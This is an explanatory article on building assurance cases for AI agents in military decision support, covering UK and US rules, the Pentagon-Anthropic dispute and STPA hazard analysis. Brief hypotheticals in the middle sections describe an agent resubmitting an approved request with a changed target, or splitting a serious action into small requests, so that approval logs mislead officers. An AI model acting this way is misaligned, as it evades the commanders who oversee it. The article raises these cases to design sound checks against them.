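# Assurance cases for AI in military decision support: specifying classification boundaries and human approval thresholds

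## What are assurance cases and military decision-support systems?

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that stated claims about a system hold in a stated context. Engineers write one when someone must decide whether to use a system that could do serious harm, and test reports alone would not show how the results bear on that decision. A safety case is an assurance case whose main claim is about safety, but assurance cases can also address security or any other property that people need to rely on.

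A military decision-support system gathers information, analyses it or recommends actions for a commander or staff, who keep the authority to decide. Armed forces are now building such systems around large language models. These systems are often required to keep classified information among the people cleared to see it and to hold serious actions until an officer approves them. An assurance case is one way to find out whether a particular system meets these requirements.

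### The parts of a case

The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British engineering association, defines an assurance case in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) as a "reasoned and compelling argument" that uses evidence to show that a system will work as intended for a particular use in a particular setting. Any such argument relies mainly on five terms.

A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system that the case must support. Evidence is material that bears on a claim, such as test results, inspection reports, design analyses and operating logs. The argument is the reasoning that explains why the evidence supports the claim for the system as fielded, which may differ from the system as tested. Context is the set of conditions under which the claim is supposed to hold. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt the claim, the evidence, or the reasoning that connects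 them.

An invented case for a backup generator shows how they fit together:

```
CLAIM     The generator powers the command post within
  |       10 seconds of a mains failure.
  |
  |------ CONTEXT   This post; at least a quarter tank of
  |                 diesel; air from -20 to 40 °C.
  |
ARGUMENT  The post stays dark for longer only if the generator
  |       starts late or the switch fails to connect it.
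  |       The evidence rules out both.
  |
  |------ EVIDENCE  Log of 300 test starts, all under 8 seconds.
  |                    ^
  |                    |
  |                 DEFEATER  All 300 starts took place in summer.
  |
  |------ EVIDENCE  Inspection and test report on the switch.
```

The defeater challenges the inference from summer starts to a claim that covers −20 °C. Every entry in the log may be accurate, and the generator may even start well in the cold. The engineers can reasonably respond by testing in winter, or by narrowing the context to warm weather and accepting a weaker claim. Adding 300 more summer starts without changing the context would not improve the case, because none of them would test the generator in the cold.

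This is why the argument matters as much as the evidence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), which proposes using such cases for the most capable AI systems, stresses that a safety case has to be about an outcome. Showing that the developers followed a design standard or used the best available tests does not establish that the system is safe enough. Reviewers also assume that the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise.

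Large cases contain hundreds of claims, and engineers usually draw them as diagrams. Goal Structuring Notation, which researchers at the University of York devised in the early 1990s, shows claims as rectangles called goals, the reasoning between them as parallelograms called strategies, and references to evidence as circles called solutions. Further symbols mark context, assumptions and justifications. One type of arrow shows that one element supports another, and a second type shows that an element supplies context. Arrows may not form a loop in which a goal supports itself. Version 3 of the standard added ways to record challenges to an argument. Claims-Arguments-Evidence, a notation associated with the London consultancy Adelard, uses the three kinds of element in its name, so there is less to learn. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* treats claim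 trees as a simplified form of the York notation. The choice between notations matters less than it might seem because, as the SCSC warns, drawing an argument does not establish that it is true.

### Where safety cases came from

Industrial systems once counted as safe if they followed design rules, such as those for valves and pressure vessels. According to Buhl and colleagues, accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s discredited this approach in energy, petrochemicals and transport, because it gave companies little reason to examine the safety of their systems as a whole.

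The best-known of these accidents was the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea on 6 July 1988, which killed 167 people. The public inquiry under Lord Cullen made 106 recommendations. The first, quoted in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), was that regulation should require the operator to submit a safety case for each of its installations. The government put that and other main recommendations into law in 1992, according to *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) by the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. Operators then had to explain why their platforms were safe, rather than wait for an inspector to find a broken rule.

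British defence applied the idea to software in the same decade. The Ministry of Defence issued an interim standard for safety-critical software, Def Stan 00-55, in 1991. According to *Safety and Assurance Cases*, a history written from Adelard's perspective, the full 1997 version was the first standard anywhere to explicitly require a software safety case. The 1997 version gave suppliers some freedom in how they justified their software, which mattered because industry had objected to the interim text.

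Safety cases are now routine in the UK Ministry of Defence. Its current guidance, *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), takes its definition from the standard Def Stan 00-056, which calls for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The guidance distinguishes the safety case, which is the whole body of argument and evidence, from the safety case report, which summarises it at a particular moment. Work on the case begins at the concept stage. Reports follow at set points, including the start of user trials and the system's entry into service, and once the system is in use they include data on how often safety-relevant events occur. Whether safety cases make systems safer is disputed. Most practitioners think they do, but Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence either way.

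### What decision-support systems do

Decision-support software takes over parts of the work that staff officers have always done, such as collecting reports, comparing plans and writing orders. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) reviews a largely American set of products and proposals and sorts their tasks into situational awareness, planning and execution, and prediction. A system may fuse drone video, ship movements and written intelligence into one map of friendly and enemy forces. It may generate courses of action, which are outline plans for a commander to choose between, or select artillery targets and match weapons to them. It may forecast whether a chosen plan will succeed. Language models can also turn a chosen plan into the text of an order. The review excludes physical control, such as guiding a missile in its last seconds, because no person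 is using the system to make a decision at that point.

The largest working example is probably the Maven Smart System of the US Department of War (the name the Department of Defense now uses). It grew out of a 2017 project to find objects in drone footage. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in a *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that it has more than 50,000 users, from operators in the field to the President, and that US forces have relied on it in this year's operation against Iran.

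Probasco and colleagues worry about decision-support systems with a broad scope. The scope of a tool that works out which ground a sniper can see from a given spot is easy to write down and test. But some early products built on language models resembled an all-purpose "battle buddy" that could identify units, analyse intelligence, propose plans and send commands to a remote vehicle. Operators are likely to use such a product for tasks that nobody has validated. In assurance terms, the developers have not defined the product's context, so any claim about it can only be vague.

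The difficulty is greater with agents. An agent is a language model with tools, memory and a control loop that carries out tasks in several steps. A language model on its own only returns text, so an officer who asks it which bridges on a route will bear a tank reads the answer and does the next step by hand. In an agent, a controlling program passes the model a task and a list of tools, such as a search over intelligence reports, a mapping service and a form for sending messages. The model returns a request to use one of them, and the program runs that tool and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the task is finished or the program stops it. The full sequence of steps, tool calls and messages is called a trajectory.

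When a model gives a single answer, a person decides whether to act on it. An agent carrying out a thirty-step task may query a restricted database at step four and send a message at step twenty before anyone has reviewed either action. CSIAC's *Agentic AI Strategic Adoption in the DoD* (2025), a report from a US defence information centre, says that agents, unlike earlier AI, can analyse data, make decisions and act with minimal human intervention. CSIS's *Lost in Definition*, a brief from the Washington think tank, notes that IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots from agentic AI, while the consultancy McKinsey seems to include them. A buyer who asks for "agentic capabilities" could therefore receive very different systems. The brief recommends asking instead what a system may start by itself and what requires human approval, which is a much better starting point for an assurance case.

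### Agent Network

The United States is already building agents of this kind into command. In its AI strategy memorandum of 9 January, the Department of War (2026) listed seven "pace-setting projects". One of them, Agent Network, was to develop agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. The department has since announced the programme's launch (on 25 June, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site).

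The Department of War announced the project in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. Stanley's office leads the work with the US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. The named contractors are Palantir, whose software underlies Maven, and Lumbra, a newer company that supplies technology for coordinating agents. The agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The department said that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders stay in charge of every decision. It also promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding, in keeping with US legal and ethical obligations.

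The promise is welcome, but it falls well short of an assurance case. The announcement specifies no evaluator, pass mark or conditions of use. Its main claim is also less definite than it sounds. If agents scan thousands of reports and present four options, the commander chooses among those four but never sees the possibilities the agents left out. The January memorandum also describes a wider role than the June announcement, because it mentions kill chain execution. An assurance case would have to specify which role it covers.

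The number of agents adds to the problem. According to Stanley, a separate platform for the department's staff had already deployed over 60,000 agents by May. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), a defence intelligence security official not directly involved in Agent Network was enthusiastic about such tools but conceded that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge.

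### Secrets and authority

Governments grade information by the damage that its disclosure would do. Britain uses OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET, and the United States uses CONFIDENTIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET. A reader needs a clearance for the level and a reason to know the contents. A caveat may also restrict readers by nationality, such as UK EYES ONLY or the American NOFORN, which bars release to foreign nationals. A French officer with a SECRET clearance in a coalition headquarters can therefore read a great deal of SECRET material, but not a SECRET report marked NOFORN.

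To keep these groups of readers apart, armed forces run separate networks, typically one for each classification level and others for sharing with allies. A classification boundary separates places or people cleared for certain information from those that are not. The proper way for information to cross it is release, an authorised decision to let the information pass to a less protected network or a wider group of readers. Software can help enforce the boundary only if each piece of data carries a label, a machine-readable mark that records its classification and who may read it.

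In June, CDO Magazine's *War Department Partners With Leading AI Firms to Expand Military AI Capabilities* (2026) reported agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their technology on classified US networks. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that the Pentagon began a pilot in October that uses AI to manage classification. The memo behind the pilot attributed "dysfunction" to outdated procedures, which suggests that the classification labels such software would depend on are not always reliable.

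Authority to act is separate from clearance to read information, so an officer cleared for every document on a network may have no authority to move an aircraft. A commander has the authority to order certain actions and may delegate part of it to particular subordinates, usually with limits on the kind of action, the area and the level of expected harm. Decisions beyond those limits go back up the chain of command. The approval threshold is the level of consequence at or above which a named human must approve an action before it is carried out.

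### The example system

Consider a fictional planning agent, the example system from here on. It runs on a national SECRET network, where it reads incoming reports and helps a headquarters keep its plans up to date. Each day it sends 200 summaries to a coalition network that several allies share. Each day it also submits 60 tasking requests, which ask a unit, an aircraft or a sensor to do something. Most are humdrum, such as a change to a fuel delivery. A few could get people killed. The headquarters has set two requirements:

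- R1: no national-only information reaches the coalition network unless an authorised officer has released it.
- R2: no tasking request at or above the approval threshold is carried out without a named officer's approval.

Any officer would understand both sentences, but an engineer would struggle to test them. R1, for example, is about information, whereas software can most easily check labels and strings of text. Suppose that a national-only report gives a ship's position, which a secret sensor picked up, and the agent writes in a coalition summary that the ship should round the cape by dawn. The summary copies no sentence from the report and carries no caveat, but an ally who reads it learns what the national-only caveat was meant to protect. If the same position had also appeared in a newspaper, it is less clear that anything has leaked.

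The word "no" also makes the claim hard to establish by testing. At 200 a day, the system sends 73,000 summaries a year. If one in 10,000 disclosed something it should not, a test on a few hundred summaries would very probably miss the problem, and the allies would receive about seven of these disclosures a year.

R2 depends on somebody knowing how serious a request is before anyone acts on it, and this often depends on circumstances outside the request. Moving a surveillance drone ten kilometres north is usually a minor action, but it is serious if a patrol is relying on that drone to warn of an ambush. One serious action can also arrive as five small requests, each below the threshold. It must also be clear exactly what the officer approved. Suppose an officer approves a flight over one road, and ten minutes later the agent resubmits the request under the same number with a different road.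 A log that records only the officer's name and the request number would show R2 as met, even though the officer never approved a flight over the second road.

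## What do defence rules and contracts require?

The headquarters in the example can choose its own requirements, but it cannot decide alone how much evidence those requirements need. In Britain, the Ministry of Defence has an AI directive that works alongside its older safety standards. In the United States, a system needs cybersecurity authorisation before it may run on a military network, and Pentagon staff have proposed a way to build AI assurance cases around such existing checks. Suppliers can also add limits by contract. This year the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disagreed over two such limits, and the dispute reached two federal courts.

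### Britain's directive on AI

Britain's main rules are in the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive known as JSP 936. It applies to all the ministry's staff at every stage of a system's life. It uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for recommended practice. The directive explicitly covers decision support, including software that develops courses of action, allocates tasks or plans logistics. It excludes common office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot as long as their output carries little risk.

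The example system is clearly in scope. The case is harder when an officer pastes national reports into an ordinary office assistant and asks for a summary that allies can read. The ministry may have bought the software as an office tool, so somebody has to notice that its output now carries a much greater risk.

JSP 936 requires teams to define the operating envelope (which it calls the "operational design domain"), meaning the tasks, users, data, tools and conditions for which the assurance case is meant to hold. The ministry warns against expecting AI to work reliably outside this envelope, and says it may still make errors inside it. Teams must therefore also have measures that "constrain or bound the system's behaviours". A bound is a limit on what the system may disclose or do, stated so that people can recognise a violation. The directive requires bounds because they make risk easier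 to quantify. For example, the worst result of a mistaken request is much easier to estimate if the planning agent can request only fuel, transport and surveillance than if it can also request artillery.

Several other provisions would affect the example system:

| Provision of JSP 936 | Force | Effect on the example system |
|---|---|---|
| A model developed with classified data takes at least the classification of that data. | Must | If engineers train the model on SECRET reports, the model itself becomes SECRET. |
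| Staff identify other sources of information where AI gives an operator advice. | Should | The headquarters works out what else an officer would consult before acting on a request. |
| An expert makes additional checks on output that supports important or risky decisions. | Should | R2 is stricter than the directive, because it makes approval compulsory. |
| Staff monitor the AI's performance and its operating conditions. | Must | Somebody looks for disclosures in the daily summaries after the system enters service. |
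| Staff withdraw a system that behaves outside acceptable bounds until the right officials have reviewed it. | Must | The agent stops when somebody finds an unauthorised disclosure. |

Because R1 allows no disclosures, the last provision would require the headquarters to withdraw the agent every seven or eight weeks if there were seven disclosures a year and it noticed every one. The directive accepts that some systems can tolerate a certain level of wrong outputs if the overall outcome is acceptable. The headquarters could therefore set its bound at a very low rate of disclosure, but a risk owner would first have to agree that some disclosures are tolerable.

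### Who judges the evidence

JSP 936 requires confidence in a system to match people's reliance on it. Risk owners, the officials who accept the remaining risk and decide whether the system may be used, must judge throughout its life whether the evidence is adequate. This is sensible, since a tool that schedules fuel deliveries needs less evidence than one that recommends targets. But JSP 936 contains no dependability scale and does not specify how many clean summaries the headquarters would need for R1, so two competent risk owners could easily give different answers.

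The directive partly answers this by comparing the AI with whatever it replaces. A team may be able to argue that the risk is no greater than when people did the same work. To use this argument for R1, the headquarters would need to know how often its officers disclosed national-only information when they wrote the summaries by hand. It probably has no reliable figure, because many such mistakes go unnoticed. Even if the average error rates were equal, the pattern of errors could differ. An agent that misunderstands a caveat may repeat the mistake in all 200 summaries that day, whereas a tired officer makes one mistake in one summary.

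The level of approval depends on an ethical risk rating, which combines the likelihood of harm with its impact. The most serious risks go to the ministry's second permanent secretary, one of its most senior civil servants, or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. Major risks go to defence-wide committees, and lesser ones stay within the organisation that runs the project. The rating should reflect residual risk, which the directive defines as the risk that remains if the controls are in place and working as intended.

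A team that expects its controls to stop every disclosure will give its system a lower rating and so get a less senior reviewer, even though the team has not yet shown in its assurance case that the controls work. It would be safer to choose the reviewer based on what would happen if the controls failed.

Project teams and their suppliers produce most of the evidence, although JSP 936 leaves the detailed roles to each organisation. Every major defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to ensure that its projects have suitable assurance. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reports that each of the ministry's component organisations has nominated one. When a system moves between organisations, the receiving organisation's officer must understand and accept the risk of using it. The organisations' boards must send the second permanent secretary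 a statement of AI ethical assurance every year, with evidence that an auditor could check.

Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow reviewed the directive's requirements in June and found eight areas of difficulty in putting them into practice. These include the adequacy of evidence and argument, the interaction between people and AI, and ethics, according to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*. They concluded that JSP 936 provides a foundation for governance, but that defence still needs better methods, guidance and organisational skills. Because they worked from the text of the directive, their list is a guide to where projects are likely to struggle, but it doesn't measure how often they do.

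The ministry's cover note calls the directive an "aiming point or ideal end state" and asks teams that cannot yet comply to understand the risk and plan a route to compliance. The ministry also promised to review the directive at least every two years, so the November 2024 version is now due for review. The Defence AI Centre, which gives technical guidance within the ministry, has published a handbook for practitioners. The law firm Burges Salmon considers it an important indication of how the ministry expects suppliers to design, evidence and assure AI in practice.

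### Safety standards and the aviation notice

Where AI could affect safety, JSP 936 requires the team to analyse the risks particular to AI and include them in the safety case for the wider system. Where appropriate, the team must also show compliance with two older standards, Def Stan 00-056 for the safety of whole systems and Def Stan 00-055 for the software in them. Def Stan 00-055 covers machine learning, which includes language models, but the ministry says that other kinds of AI may need further work.

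R2 fits easily into a safety case, because an unapproved tasking request could get someone killed. R1 is harder to fit, because Def Stan 00-056 defines safety as freedom from "unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm", and the disclosure of a secret sensor might not physically hurt anyone for years, if ever. But JSP 936 requires teams to include AI's security risks in the relevant safety cases too, so one case can cover both requirements. The team would need to take care not to overlook R1 among the physical hazards.

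Machine learning also makes it harder to trace requirements, a method these standards have long relied on. Engineers normally trace each broad requirement to a detailed one, then to the code that implements it and the test that checks it. The ministry says this trace is often lost at the detailed level in AI. For example, no line of code in a language model corresponds to "do not reveal the ship's position". JSP 936 tells teams to show instead that the training method and the data together meet the intent of the requirement. A headquarters that has bought a finished commercial model will often know too little about either to show this.

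In *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025), the Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military aviation, recommends design choices that make the AI less critical to safety. One is to add safety monitors built by traditional methods. For example, if an AI system proposes a flight path, a short conventional program can compare the path with a minimum altitude and reject it if any part is too low. Engineers can specify and test this program in the usual way, and it limits the harm a bad proposal can do.

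For early uses of machine learning in aircraft, the authority recommends models that stay fixed after training. It says that testing an AI component in all foreseeable conditions is infeasible and is no substitute for sound development. The organisation applying for certification should therefore agree its approach to assurance with the authority, acknowledge in the safety case that the AI may behave anomalously, and keep looking for counter-evidence (called "defeaters" in assurance cases) while the system is in service.

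The notice covers military air traffic management and equipment that affects an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety. It would not formally apply to the planning agent, although the authority says its principles may be useful elsewhere. The principles are much easier to apply to R2 than to R1. For R2, a conventional program can block a serious request that has no officer's approval attached, but only if something has already classed the request as serious. For R1, a program can look for caveats and forbidden words, but the summary with the instruction for a ship to round the cape by dawn contained neither.

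### The American framework

In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe how the Pentagon could build assurance cases for AI. They work for the Pentagon's chief AI office, the research organisation MITRE and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. Their framework is a proposal, so programmes do not have to follow it. It exists alongside rules such as the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, 3000.09.

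Every case in the framework has the same top-level claim, which is that within its defined scope and throughout its life, the system "will achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks". The team then divides this into narrower claims. For the example system, R1 and R2 would be claims about unacceptable risk, and a third claim would be that the headquarters' plans stay up to date. Without the third claim, an agent that sent no summaries and submitted no requests would pass.

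The work has three phases:

1. **Prepare.** The team describes the mission, the system and its scope, including foreseeable misuse. It writes the claims, and decides what evidence they need and how reviewers will examine and accept the case.
2. **Establish.** The team tests the system, analyses the results, makes improvements and tests again. It builds the case from this evidence. Stakeholders then review the case, and the system cannot leave this phase until they accept the top-level case.
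3. **Maintain.** Once the system is in use, staff monitor it, control changes, deal with incidents and return to an earlier phase when necessary.

An assurance plan sets out who will carry out the assessments, when, and with what resources. It also specifies, before the system is fielded, how staff will monitor and reassess it afterwards.

Fixing the acceptance rules during preparation is valuable because a team that has already found three disclosures in a trial will be tempted to decide that three is acceptable. Under the framework, however, developers set the criteria by which stakeholders express confidence, and Kapusta and colleagues prescribe neither an acceptable level of risk nor who should do which job. They call a system "assured" when the relevant stakeholders have sufficient confidence in the top-level claim and have accepted the case for it, so easily satisfied stakeholders could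 give that status to a system with weak evidence. Kapusta and colleagues say that the steps need more detail before programmes can use them.

Cybersecurity authorisation is older and compulsory. The team documents security controls such as access rights, encryption and logging, and assessors examine them. An authorising official then decides whether to accept the remaining risk of running the system on a particular network. Kapusta and colleagues want teams to reuse this evidence in the assurance case so that they don't have to repeat tests for different offices.

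The evidence concerns a narrower question than R1, though. For example, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that in June 2025 the government authorised Claude for cloud work at the highest levels of security certification for unclassified and controlled unclassified information. Anthropic also received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Both decisions are relevant to whether the government can trust the service and the company with its data, but they don't establish that Claude will leave a secret out of a summary.

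The same gap could appear in the example system. An assessor might confirm that only the agent's account can send files to the coalition network, that the connection is encrypted and that the log is complete. Even with all these controls working, the summary about the ship would still be sent over that connection. Kapusta and colleagues warn about such gaps between specialist reviews. In their example, penetration testers look for familiar software weaknesses and a safety board checks a robot's mechanical parts. Each review can be satisfactory on its own terms even though neither considers whether manipulated data could mislead the model.

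Agents make these gaps harder to close. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) examines several assumptions that testers have usually made but that agents call into question: that testers can specify a system's inputs and behaviour, that it connects to a fixed set of other systems, that its behaviour is repeatable and that evidence about it stays current. Giving the planning agent a new mapping tool could break all of these assumptions within a week. The paper's remedies include a bounded mission envelope, judging correctness by the agent's trajectory, and constraints that software can execute, which are much like the aviation authority's monitors.

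### Limits set by suppliers

The clearest American change of 2026 was to contracts. In the January memorandum that also announced Agent Network, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. The order presumably applies to the agreements that Google, OpenAI and other companies have since made to supply AI for classified networks.

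Anthropic's terms conflicted with that language. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the company already allowed the department to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions, and the company dropped most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that surveillance with AI could collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

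On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". The company refused, and the department designated it a supply chain risk. The department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts.

The two designations were made under different statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the appeals court in Washington, so the courts could reach opposite results. In August the California court found the first designation unlawful and held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. In September the Washington court upheld the second by two votes to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the department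 "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing national security work. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought on 20 November that the court would probably agree to do so.

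The California order's most important finding for an assurance case is that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its limits, which were purely contractual. Anthropic could not directly see how the department used Claude, so it might never have found out if the department had broken the terms. The government version of the model had a monitor that recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not intervene. Anthropic therefore had no enforcement point, which is a check outside the model through which every message or action of a given kind must pass.

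Evidence could also partly address the department's fear of manipulation. The California court found it undisputed that Anthropic has no backdoor access to Claude once it is deployed in a national security system, so the remaining risk is a change made before delivery. A customer can reduce that risk by keeping a fixed version, as the aviation authority recommends for aircraft, and by testing each replacement before accepting it. Tests could still miss a change that took effect only in rare circumstances.

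### Whether anyone could test the wording

"Any lawful use" describes what the customer may do with the model and does not set a bound on the system. Whether a use is lawful depends on facts that may lie outside the model, such as who ordered an action and for what purpose, so a tester could not derive a pass mark from the term. The department can reasonably want such a term, because a commander does not want to negotiate with a supplier during a war, but it does not support R1 or R2.

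"Lethal autonomous warfare" comes closer to setting a bound, but the phrase by itself does not settle the difficult cases. Suppose an AI agent picks a target and drafts the strike request, and an officer approves it four seconds later. Some people would say that a human made the decision, and others would say that the officer merely let the machine proceed. "Mass surveillance of Americans" also does not specify how many people make it "mass" or how to treat Americans whose messages turn up in a search aimed at foreigners.

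A testable version of the first limit might read: "No weapon fires unless a named officer has approved that target." A tester could submit unapproved requests and check whether the system blocks them all. This rule is narrower than Anthropic's probable concern because it doesn't cover how carefully the officer reviewed the target. It is also similar to R2, and a headquarters could adopt it even if no supplier asked for it.

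techUK's opinion article *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance* calls the dispute "an assurance failure", arguing that the two sides had no shared basis for resolving their disagreement and that the US military had no independent way to evaluate Claude's behaviour. This is only partly right, because agreed tests could have provided evidence on whether Claude was reliable enough for a particular weapon but could not have decided who sets the limits, which was central to Hegseth's objection. At the February meeting he said that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department.

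A buyer can refuse to give a supplier a veto and still treat its warning as a possible defeater in the assurance case. Amodei told the department that Anthropic's proposals came from its understanding of how its models behave, including their "edge cases, and failure modes". Few people outside the company have comparable knowledge. Before removing a use limit from a contract, a risk owner should ask what evidence led the supplier to propose it, then either test for the weakness that evidence suggests or exclude the use from the operating envelope.

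### Buying the evidence with the system

Britain has a particular interest in such arrangements because it relies on American technology. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, report anxiety in Westminster about a "kill switch" and call for safeguards such as mandatory testing. On paper, JSP 936 already requires the same level of confidence in bought systems as in those the ministry builds itself. Suppliers that rely on other companies' software must present compelling arguments that it does not undermine confidence in the result. The origin of all data used to train and test the AI must also be assured and documented.

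A commercial language model trained on much of the public internet probably could not literally meet the last requirement. JSP 936 allows teams to tailor requirements they cannot meet, provided they assess and manage the additional risk. For R1, the headquarters might reasonably accept that it will never see the full training data and put more effort into controlling what leaves the national network.

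Even the achievable requirements need to be written into contracts. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* finds that the directive's duties to monitor performance and to continue assurance after a model changes have not yet become concrete contract terms. Britain has no separate route for buying software or AI, so these purchases rest on assumptions that suit hardware. A tank changes little in the six months after its trials, but a supplier may replace an AI model twice in that time.

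CETaS (2024), a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, proposed that suppliers of third-party AI for British national security complete a structured system card covering the system's legal position, supply chain, performance, security and ethics. It was concerned about opaque supply chains, weak ethical checks and a lack of robust security testing. The accompanying policy brief also proposes guidance on what evidence belongs in the card, investment in staff who can review it and contract clauses that require suppliers to share information.

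The clauses are probably the most important part, because without them a supplier can leave out awkward information. A system card is also more general than an assurance case. It might include a good score on a standard security test, but the headquarters would still have to explain why that score is relevant to summaries for this coalition. For the example system, a useful contract would require the supplier to identify the exact model version, disclose known failures in handling restricted information, give notice of any change and let the headquarters keep the old version while it tests the new one. It should also state whether the supplier can change its limits on use during an operation. *AI in defence*, a fictional case study by the law firm Hogan Lovells, is about how supplier limits, fast procurement and operational need can conflict. A headquarters would do better to address those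 conflicts before signing.

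## How does an operational requirement become a testable claim?

The project team has to write both the bounds that JSP 936 calls for and the claims that the American framework calls for. For R1 and R2, the team can do this in four steps. It names the losses the headquarters wants to prevent, finds the system states that could lead to them, writes constraints that rule out those states, and turns each constraint into a claim with a pass mark. The first three steps belong to hazard analysis, the part of safety engineering that looks for ways a system could cause harm before it does.

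### From a loss to a constraint

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of hazard analysis for systems whose parts can each work and still cause an accident together. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, give the example of Navy aircraft ferrying missiles. One pilot, following a test plan, aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. The designers had programmed the software to substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile instead. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes a similar point about AI, which can operate exactly as trained and still contribute to a loss.

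The ship summary in the example system is an accident of this kind. The database supplied an accurate report, the model wrote a useful instruction, and the network delivered it.

STPA begins with losses, which can be anything that the system's stakeholders would find unacceptable. Leveson and Thomas include the "loss or leak of sensitive information". The headquarters might list three losses: friendly troops or civilians die, an adversary learns about a secret source, or the headquarters' plans fall out of date. None of these mentions the agent, because a loss should be stated without assuming its cause.

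The team then looks for hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are bad enough. For the secret source, the hazard is that national-only information that no authorised officer has released is on the coalition network. The headquarters loses nothing if no ally opens the summary, but it can only control what it sends. For the deaths, the hazard is that a unit is carrying out a serious action that no authorised officer has approved.

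Leveson and Thomas advise against naming components in a hazard statement or using words such as "unsafe", "unintended" and "accidental". "The model accidentally leaks secrets" does both. It directs attention to the model, although a badly configured network could expose the same secrets to the same allies. It also leaves testers to decide what counts as an accident.

The team writes a constraint by inverting a hazard. One inversion gives R1 in slightly different words, that national-only information must not be on the coalition network unless an authorised officer has released it. Inverting the other hazard gives R2. The exercise also produces constraints that the headquarters had not thought of. For instance, STPA requires the team to consider what must happen if a hazard occurs anyway. R1 does not require anyone to look for disclosures, but the team might add a constraint that the headquarters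 must find an unauthorised disclosure within a day and ask the allies to delete it.

Next, the team draws a diagram of who commands whom and what information comes back. It takes each command in turn and asks how that command could lead to a hazard. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, lists four ways, which apply to an officer's approval as follows:

| Problem with the command | Example |
|---|---|
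| Nobody gives it when the situation needs it. | A request to move a patrol out of danger waits for an officer who is asleep. |
| Somebody gives it when it causes a hazard. | An officer approves a flight through an area that artillery is about to shell. |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order. | A drone takes off before the approval arrives. |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long. | A standing approval for flights stays valid after a ceasefire begins. |

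Only the drone's early take-off clearly violates R2. The delay to the patrol is a more serious problem than an oversight in the wording, because the patrol could come to harm while the agent waits as R2 requires. The team therefore needs another constraint, such as "an officer shall approve or reject an urgent request within five minutes of its arrival".

Finally, the team works out why each problem might occur. An officer might move a drone away from a patrol because the screen does not show that the patrol depends on it. Leveson and Thomas treat this kind of missing feedback as a design flaw, so the team would change the screen rather than blame the officer.

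Some evidence suggests that this work improves a case. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applied STPA to a scenario for which other researchers had already sketched a safety case. It identified technical, human and organisational causes of harm that the sketch had not addressed, though the sketch was never meant to be exhaustive. Leveson and Thomas, who advocate STPA, report that in every comparison it found everything that older methods found, and more. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that STPA becomes very complex on modern systems and that its results depend on the analysts' opinions. A headquarters could check how much the results depend on the analysts by asking a second team to repeat part of the analysis.

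### From a constraint to a claim

A sensible constraint can still be impossible to test. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies STPA to advanced AI, includes a constraint that safeguards must "match or exceed the actual capabilities and autonomy level" of the model at all times. Testing this would first require measuring safeguards and capabilities on the same scale.

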